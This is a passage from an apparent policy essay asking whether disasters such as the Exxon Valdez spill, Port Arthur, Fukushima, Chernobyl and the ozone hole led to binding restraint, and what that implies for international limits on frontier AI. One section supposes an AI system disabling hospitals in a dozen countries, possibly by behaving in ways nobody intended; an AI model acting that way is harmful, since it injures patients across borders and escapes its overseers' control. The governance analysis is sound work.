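On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August 1990, 512 days later. No legislator in either chamber voted against the final text.

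A year and a half is a long time for attention to last, and other accidents probably helped sustain it. In June 1989, three spills happened within about a day, off Rhode Island, in the Delaware River and near Houston. The following February a tanker spilled oil off Huntington Beach in California, and in June 1990 another caught fire in the Gulf of Mexico. It is hard to know whether the Alaskan spill would have been enough by itself.

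The Act raised the limit on a large tanker owner's liability from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton. For a ship of 95,000 gross tons, roughly the size of the Exxon Valdez, the limit rose from about $14 million to $114 million. An owner guilty of gross negligence faced unlimited liability. The Act also opened the fund, to be financed by a tax of five cents a barrel, and required operators to plan for a worst-case spill. New tankers had to have double hulls, and older single-hulled ships had to stop carrying oil in American waters on a schedule that ran until 2015.

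Liability and planning rules don't stop anyone from shipping oil, so most of the Act falls below the level of restraint. The hull requirement reaches the fifth rung because it permanently banned a design that companies would otherwise have kept using. But the ban took effect slowly, companies had an obvious substitute, and they could still ship as much oil as before. Mitchell won the argument over state law, and Congress gave up the single national limit and, with it, the international agreements.

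The spill also stopped a bill to allow drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in Alaska. A Senate committee had approved the bill eight days before the spill, but it went no further in that Congress. Blocking it was easier than passing a new law because its opponents had to win at only one veto point.

Congress might have passed a liability law in the 1990s even without the spill. Mitchell's position had already improved when he became Senate majority leader in January 1989, before the spill. The double-hull rule would have been much less likely without the spill, because it put American rules ahead of those of other shipping nations. The Coast Guard estimated that a double hull would have reduced the spill by more than half, so legislators could say that the rule would have helped in this case. Fishing and tourism businesses had also lost money, so supporters of stricter rules included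 companies with concentrated losses, which is unusual for safety legislation.

### Port Arthur and Australia's National Firearms Agreement

Australia's constitution leaves gun ownership mostly to the states, so uniform rules need six states and two territories to agree. After two mass shootings in Melbourne in 1987, Prime Minister Bob Hawke met the premiers to discuss common laws, but Queensland and Tasmania refused. Barrie Unsworth, the premier of New South Wales, said afterwards that it would take a massacre in Tasmania to get reform. Unsworth lost office three months later, after shooters had campaigned against his gun laws. He had other problems too, but many politicians took his defeat as a warning. Police ministers kept discussing national standards, and states tightened some rules after a shooting in Sydney in 1991, but their laws still differed widely.

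On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at and around Port Arthur, a historic site in Tasmania. On 10 May, 12 days later, the police ministers of every state and territory accepted the National Firearms Agreement. The states then had to pass their own legislation, most of it over the following year, so the 12 days aren't strictly comparable with the time it took to enact the American laws.

The agreement banned most civilians from owning semi-automatic rifles, semi-automatic shotguns and pump-action shotguns. Anyone who wanted another kind of gun needed a licence and a genuine reason other than self-defence. Owners had to register every gun, and buyers had to wait 28 days. The agreement reached the fifth rung because it combined a ban on some weapons with licensing for the rest.

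The states gave up less than legislators did in the American cases. Farmers could still apply for some low-powered semi-automatics, and clay-target shooters later got an exemption. In July several states wanted to let owners keep semi-automatics with magazines altered to hold fewer rounds. Prime Minister John Howard refused because owners could reverse the change.

Without Port Arthur, uneven state laws would probably have lasted years longer. But the shootings of 1987 had not led to national rules, so the event can't be the whole explanation. The death toll in 1996 was much higher, and the shooting happened in a state that had refused to cooperate. Political conditions were also unusually good. Howard had won a large majority eight weeks earlier. His coalition included the National Party, which represented many of the rural voters most opposed to the agreement, and its leader, Tim Fischer,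 defended it to them. Conservative parties governed five of the six states, and the federal Labor opposition supported the plan. Howard also threatened a referendum to transfer power over guns to the federal government, so a premier who refused might have had less influence than one who agreed.

The opposition was weaker than it might have been because Australia had very few gun manufacturers. Most of those who stood to lose were owners, and the government bought around 640,000 guns from them with money from a temporary increase in the levy that helps fund public health care. Compensation removes the complaint that owners are paying for everyone else's safety, though it doesn't persuade people who object to a ban on principle. Governments would find it much harder to compensate companies for not releasing an AI model, partly because nobody could say how much the model would have earned.

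### Germany's nuclear exit after Fukushima

In 2002, a German government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law to phase out nuclear power. The law gave each reactor a fixed amount of electricity that it could still produce, and the government expected the last one to close in the early 2020s. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats reversed this decision in the autumn of 2010, giving the seven oldest reactors another eight years and the other ten another fourteen, as the four utilities that ran them had wanted. The opposition parties promised to restore the old law but didn't have the votes.

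On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Three days later the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, suspended the extension of reactor operating lives, and the authorities took the oldest reactors offline. On 27 March her Christian Democrats lost control of Baden-Württemberg, a state they had led since 1953, to a coalition led by the Greens. An ethics commission appointed by Merkel recommended that Germany give up nuclear power within ten years. On 30 June the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted for the exit by 513 to 79. The president signed the law on 31 July, 142 days after the accident.

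Eight reactors closed for good, and the other nine got final closing dates, the last at the end of 2022. The Greens had wanted to finish by 2017 but voted for the later date. The law ended the commercial use of nuclear power permanently, which puts it on the fifth rung. (The last three reactors in fact ran until April 2023, because of the energy shortage that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.)

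The accident revealed little about German reactors. In May the government's reactor safety advisers reported that the plants were better protected against flooding and loss of power than Fukushima had been. Merkel said she had changed her mind about the remaining risk because the accident had happened in such a technologically advanced country. That may be true, but it is difficult to separate this motive from an electoral one. When she suspended the extension, an important state election was two weeks away, and a majority of Germans had disliked nuclear power for years.

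The speed of the nuclear exit created legal and financial problems for the government. Courts later found that the first order to shut RWE's plant at Biblis was unlawful because the authorities had not given the company a proper hearing before issuing it. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the four utilities about €2.4 billion for losses connected with the exit.

Without Fukushima, the reactors would probably have run under the extension until at least the 2013 election. The Free Democrats lost all their seats that year, and Merkel then governed with the Social Democrats, who might have insisted on shortening the reactors' lives again. So the accident brought forward and hardened a policy that one side of German politics already supported and had once enacted. Energy companies were also divided. Many municipal utilities had opposed the extension because they had invested in their own plants,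 expecting the reactors to close. Renewable energy employed roughly 370,000 people by 2010.

### How much the events explain

| Case | Who had blocked it | Days from event | Strongest measure (rung) | Main thing dropped | Likely result without the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1938 | Medicine makers, publishers, growers, the FTC | 257 | Review of new drugs before sale (3) | FDA control of advertising | A new law without that review |
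| United States, 1962 | Drug companies and allied senators | 87 | Approval only with proof that a drug works (3) | Compulsory patent licences | A milder law, some years later |
| United States, 1990 | Both sides of a dispute over state law | 512 | Gradual ban on single-hull tankers (5) | A national limit on liability | A liability law, probably without the ban |
| Australia, 1996 | State governments | 12, to the agreement | Ban on most semi-automatic long guns (5) | Very little | Uneven state laws |
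| Germany, 2011 | The governing coalition and four utilities | 142 | Permanent closure of all reactors (5) | An exit by 2017 | Longer reactor lives until at least 2013 |

The entries in the last column are guesses, and someone who knows one of these countries well might reasonably change one. If they are roughly right, asking whether the disaster caused the law seems too crude. In the three American cases, some law was fairly likely to pass eventually, and the disaster mostly affected its timing and its strictest provisions. The Australian agreement depended most on the disaster.

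Existing drafts help explain what these rules contained, but not when they passed, because reformers had had drafts for years and kept losing. The clearest example is Kefauver's requirement for proof of effectiveness, which survived although the disaster wasn't about effectiveness. The new-drug section of 1938 is an exception to gabsherm's claim about existing proposals, because the original drafters had left licensing out and Copeland introduced the section after the deaths. He could add it quickly because he had a larger bill to attach it to and experienced officials to consult. A stalled bill may therefore be useful to reformers even if its main provisions are weaker than they would like.

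A credible agency mattered most in the two drug cases. The FDA could find the elixir and say exactly which power it lacked. By 1962 it had that power, granted in 1938, and an official who had used it and had obviously been right. The first step in restraining medicines thus made the second easier. The other cases depended more on elected leaders. In Germany, the technical advisers, if anything, gave the government reasons to keep the reactors open.

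Divisions among the affected businesses explain much of what happened in Germany and some of what happened in the oil case. In the drug cases, companies' ability to accept the new rules and still protect their profits seems to have mattered more. The new-drug section of 1938 left most established remedies alone, so the companies that had fought hardest against the original bill had less reason to oppose that section. Drug companies kept their patents in 1962, and tanker owners could buy new ships. German utilities were the exception because they permanently lost the use of working plants, though they owned other power stations and eventually received compensation.

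These cases partly support the second and third premises of the pivotal-moment argument. Officeholders adopted limits they had previously refused, and at least one provision in every case stopped or delayed something that companies or owners wanted to do. But public attention was only part of the reason, and perhaps a small part in 1938. The strictness of a measure also did not depend on how quickly it passed. Australia took 12 days to agree to a ban, while Congress took 512 days to adopt one that would not be complete for another 25 years.

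For AI, the 1938 Act is probably the closest comparison, because it let officials stop a new product before anyone could buy it. A similar rule for AI could apply only to new frontier models and leave existing ones on sale, which might reduce opposition from companies that mostly sell or build on older models. But officials would need a way to tell which new models are dangerous. Ballentine points out that a few simple tests on animals would have shown that the elixir was lethal, and that medical journals had already reported the solvent's toxicity. Legislators in 1938 could require a safety test because they knew roughly what such a test would be. If an AI system caused a disaster that no test could have predicted, legislators would find it harder to write a similar requirement.

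## International agreements after crises

Governments have signed treaties within months of a disaster, but the fastest treaties required little of them. After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, governments adopted two conventions in five months, neither of which limited reactors. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 capped the use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but governments adopted it thirteen years after scientists first warned about those chemicals.

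### Why a treaty is harder to get than a law

With few exceptions, a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, whereas a national law applies even to legislators who voted against it. Australia's state governments each had to accept the gun agreement of 1996, but John Howard could at least threaten them with a referendum. No one can make such a threat to the United States or China. The UN Security Council can issue binding orders, but any of its five permanent members can block them.

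Willing states can make an agreement without a state that refuses to join, and this works well enough if that state is unimportant. If it is the main producer or a military rival, it may gain from the others' restraint, which gives them less reason to accept limits.

Rivals also need a way to check on each other. In a hypothetical example, two states would each gain 10 units of security if both stopped a dangerous project. A state that stops while its rival secretly continues loses 30, and without an agreement neither gains or loses anything. Signing is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival cheats is below 25 percent. If inspectors would catch 80 percent of cheating before it did any damage, a state could reasonably sign even if it thought its rival was 60 percent likely to cheat. But inspectors have to look at things a government wants to hide, so it may dislike the inspections as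 much as the limit itself.

Someone also has to invite the governments, supply a draft and employ people who understand the subject. A rival government is badly placed to do this, so it helps if a body that all of them accept already exists.

### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test, and the wind carried radioactive material across much of Europe. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout on 28 April. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it to do so, and no general treaty required it to tell anyone.

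The idea of such a treaty was several years old. Fischer writes in a history of the IAEA that, after Three Mile Island, the agency's director general recommended conventions on notification and on emergency assistance. The governments on the agency's board turned him down because they thought clear guidelines would be enough.

The IAEA's board changed its mind within a month of the Chernobyl accident. The leaders of the seven largest Western economies called for a notification convention on 5 May, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international warning system on 14 May. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the board decided on 21 May to have government experts draft both conventions. The experts met in July and August and worked from the earlier guidelines, and a special conference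 adopted their texts on 26 September. Fischer calls this a speed record for agreements between governments. The board's change of mind also supports the second premise of the pivotal-moment argument.

The agreement they adopted was on the lowest of the five rungs. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to notify "forthwith" any country that an accident may physically affect, and then to supply what it knows about the release. The duty applies only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. Nuclear weapons are not among the items covered. States "may" give notice of accidents outside the duty.

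Two-thirds of the convention's parties can adopt an amendment, but it binds only those that later consent to it. A state can also refuse arbitration in advance, and it can leave on a year's notice. These easy terms probably helped the convention spread. It entered into force on 27 October 1986, after three states had consented, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* now lists 136 parties, four of them international organisations.

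The IAEA had a nearly complete set of safety codes for building and running reactors. Its board had made them voluntary in 1974, and governments again refused to make them binding in the 1980s. The conference that adopted the two conventions also declared that each country was responsible for the safety of its own nuclear energy. While the experts were meeting that August, the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Post-Mortem* doubted that the agency was ready or able to clamp down on countries with weak standards.

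The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994. It commits countries to follow general principles and to submit reports for other members to review every three years. Its drafters left out the IAEA codes, partly because they reasonably feared that a treaty would freeze technical standards that would need to change. They could have avoided that problem by requiring countries to meet the current version of the codes.

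### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer, so the potential harm was large. Nobody had yet observed that harm, and the industry disputed the theory, but the United States still banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps.

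International talks began in 1982 under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and soon stalled, with each side proposing a rule it already met. The countries that had banned sprays wanted everyone else to ban them. The European Community, whose companies had spare factories, preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have left them room to expand.

On 22 March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and information exchange and left any limits to a later protocol. Eight weeks later, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. Their report of this ozone hole came too late to have prompted the convention.

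Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Richer countries had to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then halve it in two steps before the end of the 1990s. Poorer countries got ten more years. Members could not import CFCs from countries that stayed out, so those countries lost export markets. The protocol was a cap, the fourth rung, and it became a ban when the parties agreed in 1990 to end CFC production.

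Its drafters also limited the veto. Parties can tighten the limits on a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds majority, and the decision binds even those that voted against it. A state accepts this procedure when it joins. Adding a new chemical still requires each state's consent.

How much the ozone hole contributed is disputed. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators did not discuss it because nobody could yet explain it. The strongest evidence that chlorine was responsible came from research flights over Antarctica, whose first results appeared two weeks after the signing. The political scientist Karen Litfin thinks the hole mattered anyway. Models at the time suggested that a freeze or a small cut might be nearly sufficient, and she argues that governments went further because the hole had made them less willing to trust the models. But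 halving consumption was also roughly midway between the 95 percent cut that the Americans proposed and the freeze that the Europeans preferred. The hole probably contributed more to the 1990 ban, by which time scientists had established its cause.

Substitutes for CFCs partly explain why the agreement was possible. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely. In September 1986 it came out in favour of international limits and said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. So in 1987 substitutes for many uses were still only a reasonable prospect, and the protocol helped bring them about. Limits were also easier for DuPont to accept because CFCs made up only about 2 percent of its sales. An environmental group's lawsuit had already made new American rules likely,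 and international limits would at least apply to DuPont's European competitors too.

### The Cuban missile crisis and the test ban

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The two governments came close to war before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. During the crisis, messages between the leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, known as the hotline, which restrained neither side and needed no inspection. The United States had already proposed such a link in April 1962, before the crisis.

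The other result was a treaty on nuclear tests, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating since October 1958. Tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive fallout around the world, and by the late 1950s the public in many countries wanted them to stop. The three countries suspended testing while they talked, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the others followed.

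The talks had stalled over underground tests. A small underground explosion could look like an earthquake on a distant seismograph, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, at first about twenty times a year. Soviet leaders regarded the inspections as spying. After the missile crisis, Khrushchev offered two or three a year. Kennedy asked for eight to ten, and his negotiators later came down to seven. Neither side closed the remaining gap, and by the spring of 1963 the talks had stalled again.

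In July, Khrushchev accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory, for instance by collecting radioactive dust, so the ban required no inspectors. President Dwight Eisenhower had proposed an atmospheric ban in 1959, and in August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain had submitted a draft treaty much like the final one. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the treaty on 5 August 1963.

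The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, though nearly all the later ones were underground. France and China did not sign and went on testing in the atmosphere.

The crisis probably made both leaders more willing to accept a limited deal that had already been proposed. They also had other reasons. Each had just finished a large series of atmospheric tests, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China and had more to gain from better relations with the West. Even coming close to nuclear war did not get either government to compromise on inspection.

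### The Baruch Plan

The alarm that followed Hiroshima was not enough to bind states to an agreement on atomic weapons. The United States destroyed the city with an atomic bomb on 6 August 1945, and many scientists and politicians soon concluded that no country should control such weapons. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to set up a commission on atomic energy.

In June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or manage every potentially dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and permanent members of the Security Council could not veto the punishment. Baruch told the commission there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the system of control was working.

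Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with the opposite sequence, in which states would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones before discussing controls. He also refused to give up the veto. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory while the United States still had the only bombs, and under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed without knowing what Soviet laboratories were doing. The Soviet government was already working on a bomb, and the United States tested two at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks.

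On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and it got no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

This was by far the most ambitious of the four attempts, so its failure doesn't show that a smaller proposal would also have failed. But 1946 had almost all the conditions that people hope a warning shot will create. The danger was obvious and recent, the public was frightened, and experts had worked out a detailed plan before the opposing interests had fully formed.

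### Five conditions

A comparison of several crises, including Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, suggests that five conditions make an international agreement more likely to follow:

1. **Existing institution.** A body with technical expertise, which rivals already accept, can convene them and draft a text.
2. **Clear attribution.** Governments agree on what caused the harm.
3. **Harm across borders.** The damage reaches several countries, so they have a common interest in preventing more of it.
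4. **Political alignment.** The main governments see an agreement as being in their interest.
5. **Available solution.** Somebody has a workable remedy ready.

The scores below are for individual proposals rather than whole crises, because the same crisis may suit one proposal and not another. Several of the scores are debatable.

| Proposal | Existing institution | Clear attribution | Harm across borders | Political alignment | Available solution | Result |
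|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of nuclear accidents, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adopted (rung 1) |
| Binding reactor standards, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Cuts in CFCs, 1987 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Adopted (rung 4) |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Adopted (rung 5) |
| Full test ban, 1963 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Not agreed |
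| International control of atomic energy, 1946 | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | Not agreed |

In 1963 there was already a disarmament conference in Geneva, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled the Partial Test Ban Treaty themselves in Moscow. The Cuban missile crisis had threatened many countries without harming them, and the two sides blamed each other for it. In 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission was only months old, and the atomic bombs had done their damage in one country, Japan, at the end of a war it had lost.

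Political alignment is the only condition that matches the result in every row. Reactor standards in 1986 met the other four conditions, including having a text, and still failed. This limits the list's use for prediction, because the easiest way to tell whether governments are aligned is to see whether they sign. The other four conditions are easier to check beforehand, and they probably affect how fast aligned governments can act. Without the IAEA, for example, Western and Soviet officials would have had to agree on a host, a procedure and a set of trusted experts before anyone could start drafting.

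The conditions also do not indicate how strict an agreement will be. Notification of accidents, the weakest measure in the table, has the best score.

### Preparing the agreement before the crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published in March by the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that enforceable international limits on frontier AI are close to impossible at present. The United States can regulate its own companies if it wants to, so it has little reason to accept a treaty that constrains them. China can't accept a treaty that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Smaller powers mostly want access to the technology. Regulators everywhere depend on companies for information about what the models can do.

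They conclude that rapid progress may only be possible once a crisis has made inaction too damaging. They don't want a crisis, and they describe preparing for one as second best. In their account, four things determine whether a crisis leads to good rules. Governments have to see the event as a collective threat, someone with recognised authority has to take charge, institutions have to exist that can turn decisions into action, and the main players' incentives have to stay aligned after the emergency.

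Their most encouraging case is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at about the same time, so their governments had similar reasons to cooperate. Officials understood fairly well how the panic was spreading. Central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and emergency powers to respond. The G20, a group of large economies, became the main forum for economic coordination, and governments created the Financial Stability Board out of an older body. New international standards, known as Basel III, required banks to hold more capital. Poorer countries had little say in any of this, although the crisis had hurt them too.

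WannaCry, the second case Wilkinson and colleagues examine, was malicious software that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A security researcher stopped it that evening by buying a domain name. Britain afterwards centralised its response to cyber emergencies, but Wilkinson and colleagues find that the attack changed very little internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready. They also say it clarified that states should not attack hospitals and similar services. This was a modest result, since governments at the UN had already endorsed similar norms in 2015. Investigators later linked the attack to North Korea, but no binding rule followed.

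Most of their recommendations are things that governments and companies could do before a crisis:

- **Draft agreements.** Diplomats would write treaty texts in separable parts, with agreed "red lines" that activate particular measures.
- **Technical authorities.** National AI safety institutes, which test models, would get money and a formal role in emergencies. Governments would define in advance what triggers emergency powers, with courts and legislatures able to check their use.
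- **Means of intervention.** Developers would build ways to shut models down, and governments would invest in tools for monitoring and verification.
- **Shared explanations.** Countries would investigate incidents jointly and rehearse their response, so that they are less likely to disagree about what happened.
- **Private channels.** Officials and experts in rival countries would be able to reach each other quickly, as with the hotline.

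They also want companies to share more safety information with governments, and they want poorer countries to get help to take part in the negotiations.

Their example of a ready-made draft is an American-led proposal to phase down another group of chemicals, hydrofluorocarbons, under the Montreal Protocol. The proposal existed for years before the parties adopted it in 2016 as the Kigali Amendment. This is good evidence that drafts can remain usable for years, but no sudden crisis preceded the amendment, so it is weaker evidence of how much a draft helps during one.

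### Do crises weaken vetoes?

According to Wilkinson and colleagues, crisis conditions "compress decision timelines, weaken vetoes and elevate coordination as a solution". The claim about vetoes matters most for restraint. It must mean that states become less willing to refuse a treaty, since a crisis doesn't change their legal right to refuse.

Chernobyl suggests that a crisis can make an international agreement feasible, at least on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents. The paper says that Cold War tensions had previously blocked the 1986 conventions, but Fischer's account suggests that the obstacle was governments' ordinary reluctance to take on international obligations. After Three Mile Island, France, West Germany, Canada and Britain all stressed that nuclear safety was a national responsibility, and the board as a whole saw no need for a treaty. By 1986 it had become embarrassing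 to defend the right not to warn one's neighbours, and governments lost very little by giving it up.

Governments still objected to costly nuclear safety rules after a second disaster, the 2011 accident at Fukushima. *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015) reports that Russia and Switzerland proposed making IAEA safety standards and inspections by foreign experts compulsory, but China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In December 2013 Switzerland then proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have set specific targets for new and existing reactors. Most European governments supported it, but the United States and other countries with older reactors objected that some plants would have to close.

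Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* reports that Russia also opposed the amendment. In February 2015, the convention's 77 members unanimously adopted a non-binding declaration instead, after concluding that they could not reach consensus on the Swiss text (IAEA, 2015). Even if the amendment had won the two-thirds majority it needed to pass, three-quarters of the members would still have had to ratify it.

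The first refusals came soon after the Fukushima accident, when attention was at its height. Waning attention may explain only the final defeat in 2015.

The financial crisis supports the claim about vetoes in a narrower sense. Emergency powers let officials act without the usual approvals, but only over their own countries' banks and budgets. Internationally, governments worked through bodies that can't make binding rules. The Basel standards have no legal force until each country puts them into its own rules. This suited states that wanted to keep their veto, and most large economies adopted the standards anyway because their banks do business with each other.

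In 1963 Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate, which eventually approved the test ban by 80 votes to 19. The military chiefs' objection had not weakened by itself, so he won them over by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests, which preserved what they cared about most. On this evidence, a crisis makes a state less likely to block an agreement that requires it to give up little, but does much less to make it accept one that requires it to give up a lot.

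### What an AI crisis could produce

If an AI system disabled hospitals in a dozen countries, the harm would cross borders about as clearly as nuclear fallout did. But it might hit some powers much harder than others, and a country that escaped might see the damage as its rivals' problem.

An AI incident would be harder to attribute than a reactor accident. Investigators would have to work out whether the model had behaved in a way nobody intended, a customer had deployed it carelessly, or somebody had used it as a weapon. The developer would hold much of the evidence, and a government that distrusted the developer's home country might not believe the findings.

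AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. The UN has a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, and several governments have safety institutes that cooperate, but none of these combines technical staff with the standing to bring the United States and China together to negotiate. The AI dialogue that those two governments announced in September 2026 might help bring them together.

Whether an agreement meets the last two conditions depends on what it would do. A duty to warn other countries about a dangerous incident needs little verification, and diplomats could copy much of the text from 1986. Both governments might want it for their own protection. A limit on training frontier models currently meets neither condition. Each government expects large economic and military gains from being ahead, and the technology for checking what a rival's chips are doing does not yet exist at scale. The industry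 would also lose its main product, whereas DuPont gave up a small part of its business and expected to sell the replacement.

The test ban suggests looking for a limit that rivals can check from outside. Very large data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of land, power and cooling, but the computing inside them is easy to hide. So a cap on building the largest new data centres might be easier to agree on than a cap on training, if both governments wanted one. Training in existing data centres could continue, much as underground testing did after 1963.

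## Crises that brought no restraint, or its opposite

The elixir deaths of 1937, the Exxon Valdez spill and Chernobyl are famous among people who study regulation partly because a law or treaty followed each. Historians have much less to write about when a shock changes nothing, so a list of famous cases leaves out most of the failures. It also can't show whether restraint would have been just as common without a shock.

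The counts below are invented. In each imaginary world, researchers divided history into quiet periods and periods that began with a shock, then checked whether a government adopted a new limit within two years.

| Invented world | Shock, then a limit | Shock, no limit | Quiet, then a limit | Quiet, no limit | Rate after shocks | Rate in quiet periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks make no difference | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 | 10% | 10% |
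| Shocks help but usually fail | 10 | 90 | 18 | 882 | 10% | 2% |
| Shocks work half the time | 10 | 10 | 18 | 882 | 50% | 2% |

A book about limits that followed shocks would describe the same ten cases in all three worlds, so it couldn't show whether shocks cause restraint. That requires comparing the last two columns. An advocate deciding whether to spend her savings after a shock also needs to know how often limits follow shocks. In the second world, a shock makes a limit five times as likely, but nine out of ten shocks still bring no limit.

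Even the full table uses "no limit" both for governments that did nothing and for those that loosened their existing rules or paid to speed up the technology.

### Natural hazards

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, compared countries hit hard by disasters with countries hit less hard. In 2005 governments had adopted a United Nations plan listing 22 things a country could do to reduce the risk from floods, storms, earthquakes and similar events. Every two years until 2015, governments graded their own progress on each from 1 to 5. For 85 countries, Nohrstedt and colleagues subtracted the average grade for 2007–2011 from the average for 2011–2015, then tested whether grades rose more where hazards in the earlier period had been unusually frequent or severe by that country's own standards.

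The grades did not rise more in those countries. Sixty-three of the 85 reported some improvement, but its size had a very weak and slightly negative correlation with the number of events, the deaths, the people affected and the economic losses. Controlling for income, starting grades and the type of hazard made no real difference. Countries varied a lot. Chile and Japan both suffered losses far above their thirty-year averages, Japan's partly from the 2011 tsunami, but Chile then reported the second-largest improvement of any country while Japan reported none.

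Governments graded themselves, no outsider verified the grades, and officials who have just lived through a disaster may grade more harshly. The timing could also hide an effect. A country that reacted quickly to a flood in 2008 would have raised its grade for the first period and so reduced its measured improvement. Preparedness should also be easier to adopt than a limit on AI, because a flood warning system costs money but doesn't stop a company from selling its product. If disasters don't reliably produce even preparedness, there is less reason to believe the third premise of the pivotal-moment argument.

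*Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022), a later study, found more of an effect among cities. It matched 3,604 protective steps that cities reported in 2018 and 2019 with 673 recent disasters. Disasters had limited influence overall, and deaths had almost none. But in countries with stable politics and meritocratic government, larger economic losses led cities to prepare for the same type of disaster. More frequent disasters were also associated with fewer steps against hazards a city had not recently experienced. This counts against the hope that a small AI accident will make governments prepare for a larger one of a different kind.

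Laws to cut greenhouse gas emissions are closer to restraint, since they limit what companies may do. In early 1990, a series of storms hit western Europe within 35 days. *The Impact of Climate Disasters on Climate Action* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2025) identifies four countries where that year was far outside the normal range: Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Over the next decade, these four adopted an average of about 0.3 fewer emissions laws each than twelve neighbouring countries. Galanis and colleagues suspect that governments spent money on storm protection instead, but they had no data to test this. Because the study has only four affected countries and few emissions laws were adopted in any country, it is decent evidence that the storms did not cause a surge in legislation but poor evidence that they prevented one.

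The MIT Press Reader's *Do Extreme Weather Events Change Climate Policy?* describes a broader comparison by the political scientist Lauri Peterson. He also found little effect overall, except that disasters spurred climate policy in well-functioning democracies. The storm study covered only democracies, so the two results seem to conflict.

### Mass shootings and state gun laws

Gun laws are a more direct test of the third premise, because a legislature can respond to a shooting by restricting guns or by making them easier to carry. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin 2019; journal version 2020) covers 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all fifty American states between 1990 and 2014. It counts shootings that killed at least four people, three or more of them unrelated to the killer, and that had no connection with gangs or other crime. Because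 nobody can predict which state will have the next such shooting, the paper can compare a state's lawmaking before and after a shooting with lawmaking in the other states over the same years.

Public attention to mass shootings changed the legislative agenda. A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills in its state by about 15 percent the following year, or 2.4 bills in an average state, and more television coverage was associated with more bills. One death in a mass shooting had about the same effect on the number of bills as 125 ordinary gun murders, though that estimate is imprecise.

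Luca and colleagues found that a mass shooting roughly doubled the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions in states with Republican legislatures. They found no significant effect on laws in states with Democratic legislatures, or on the number of laws that tightened restrictions.

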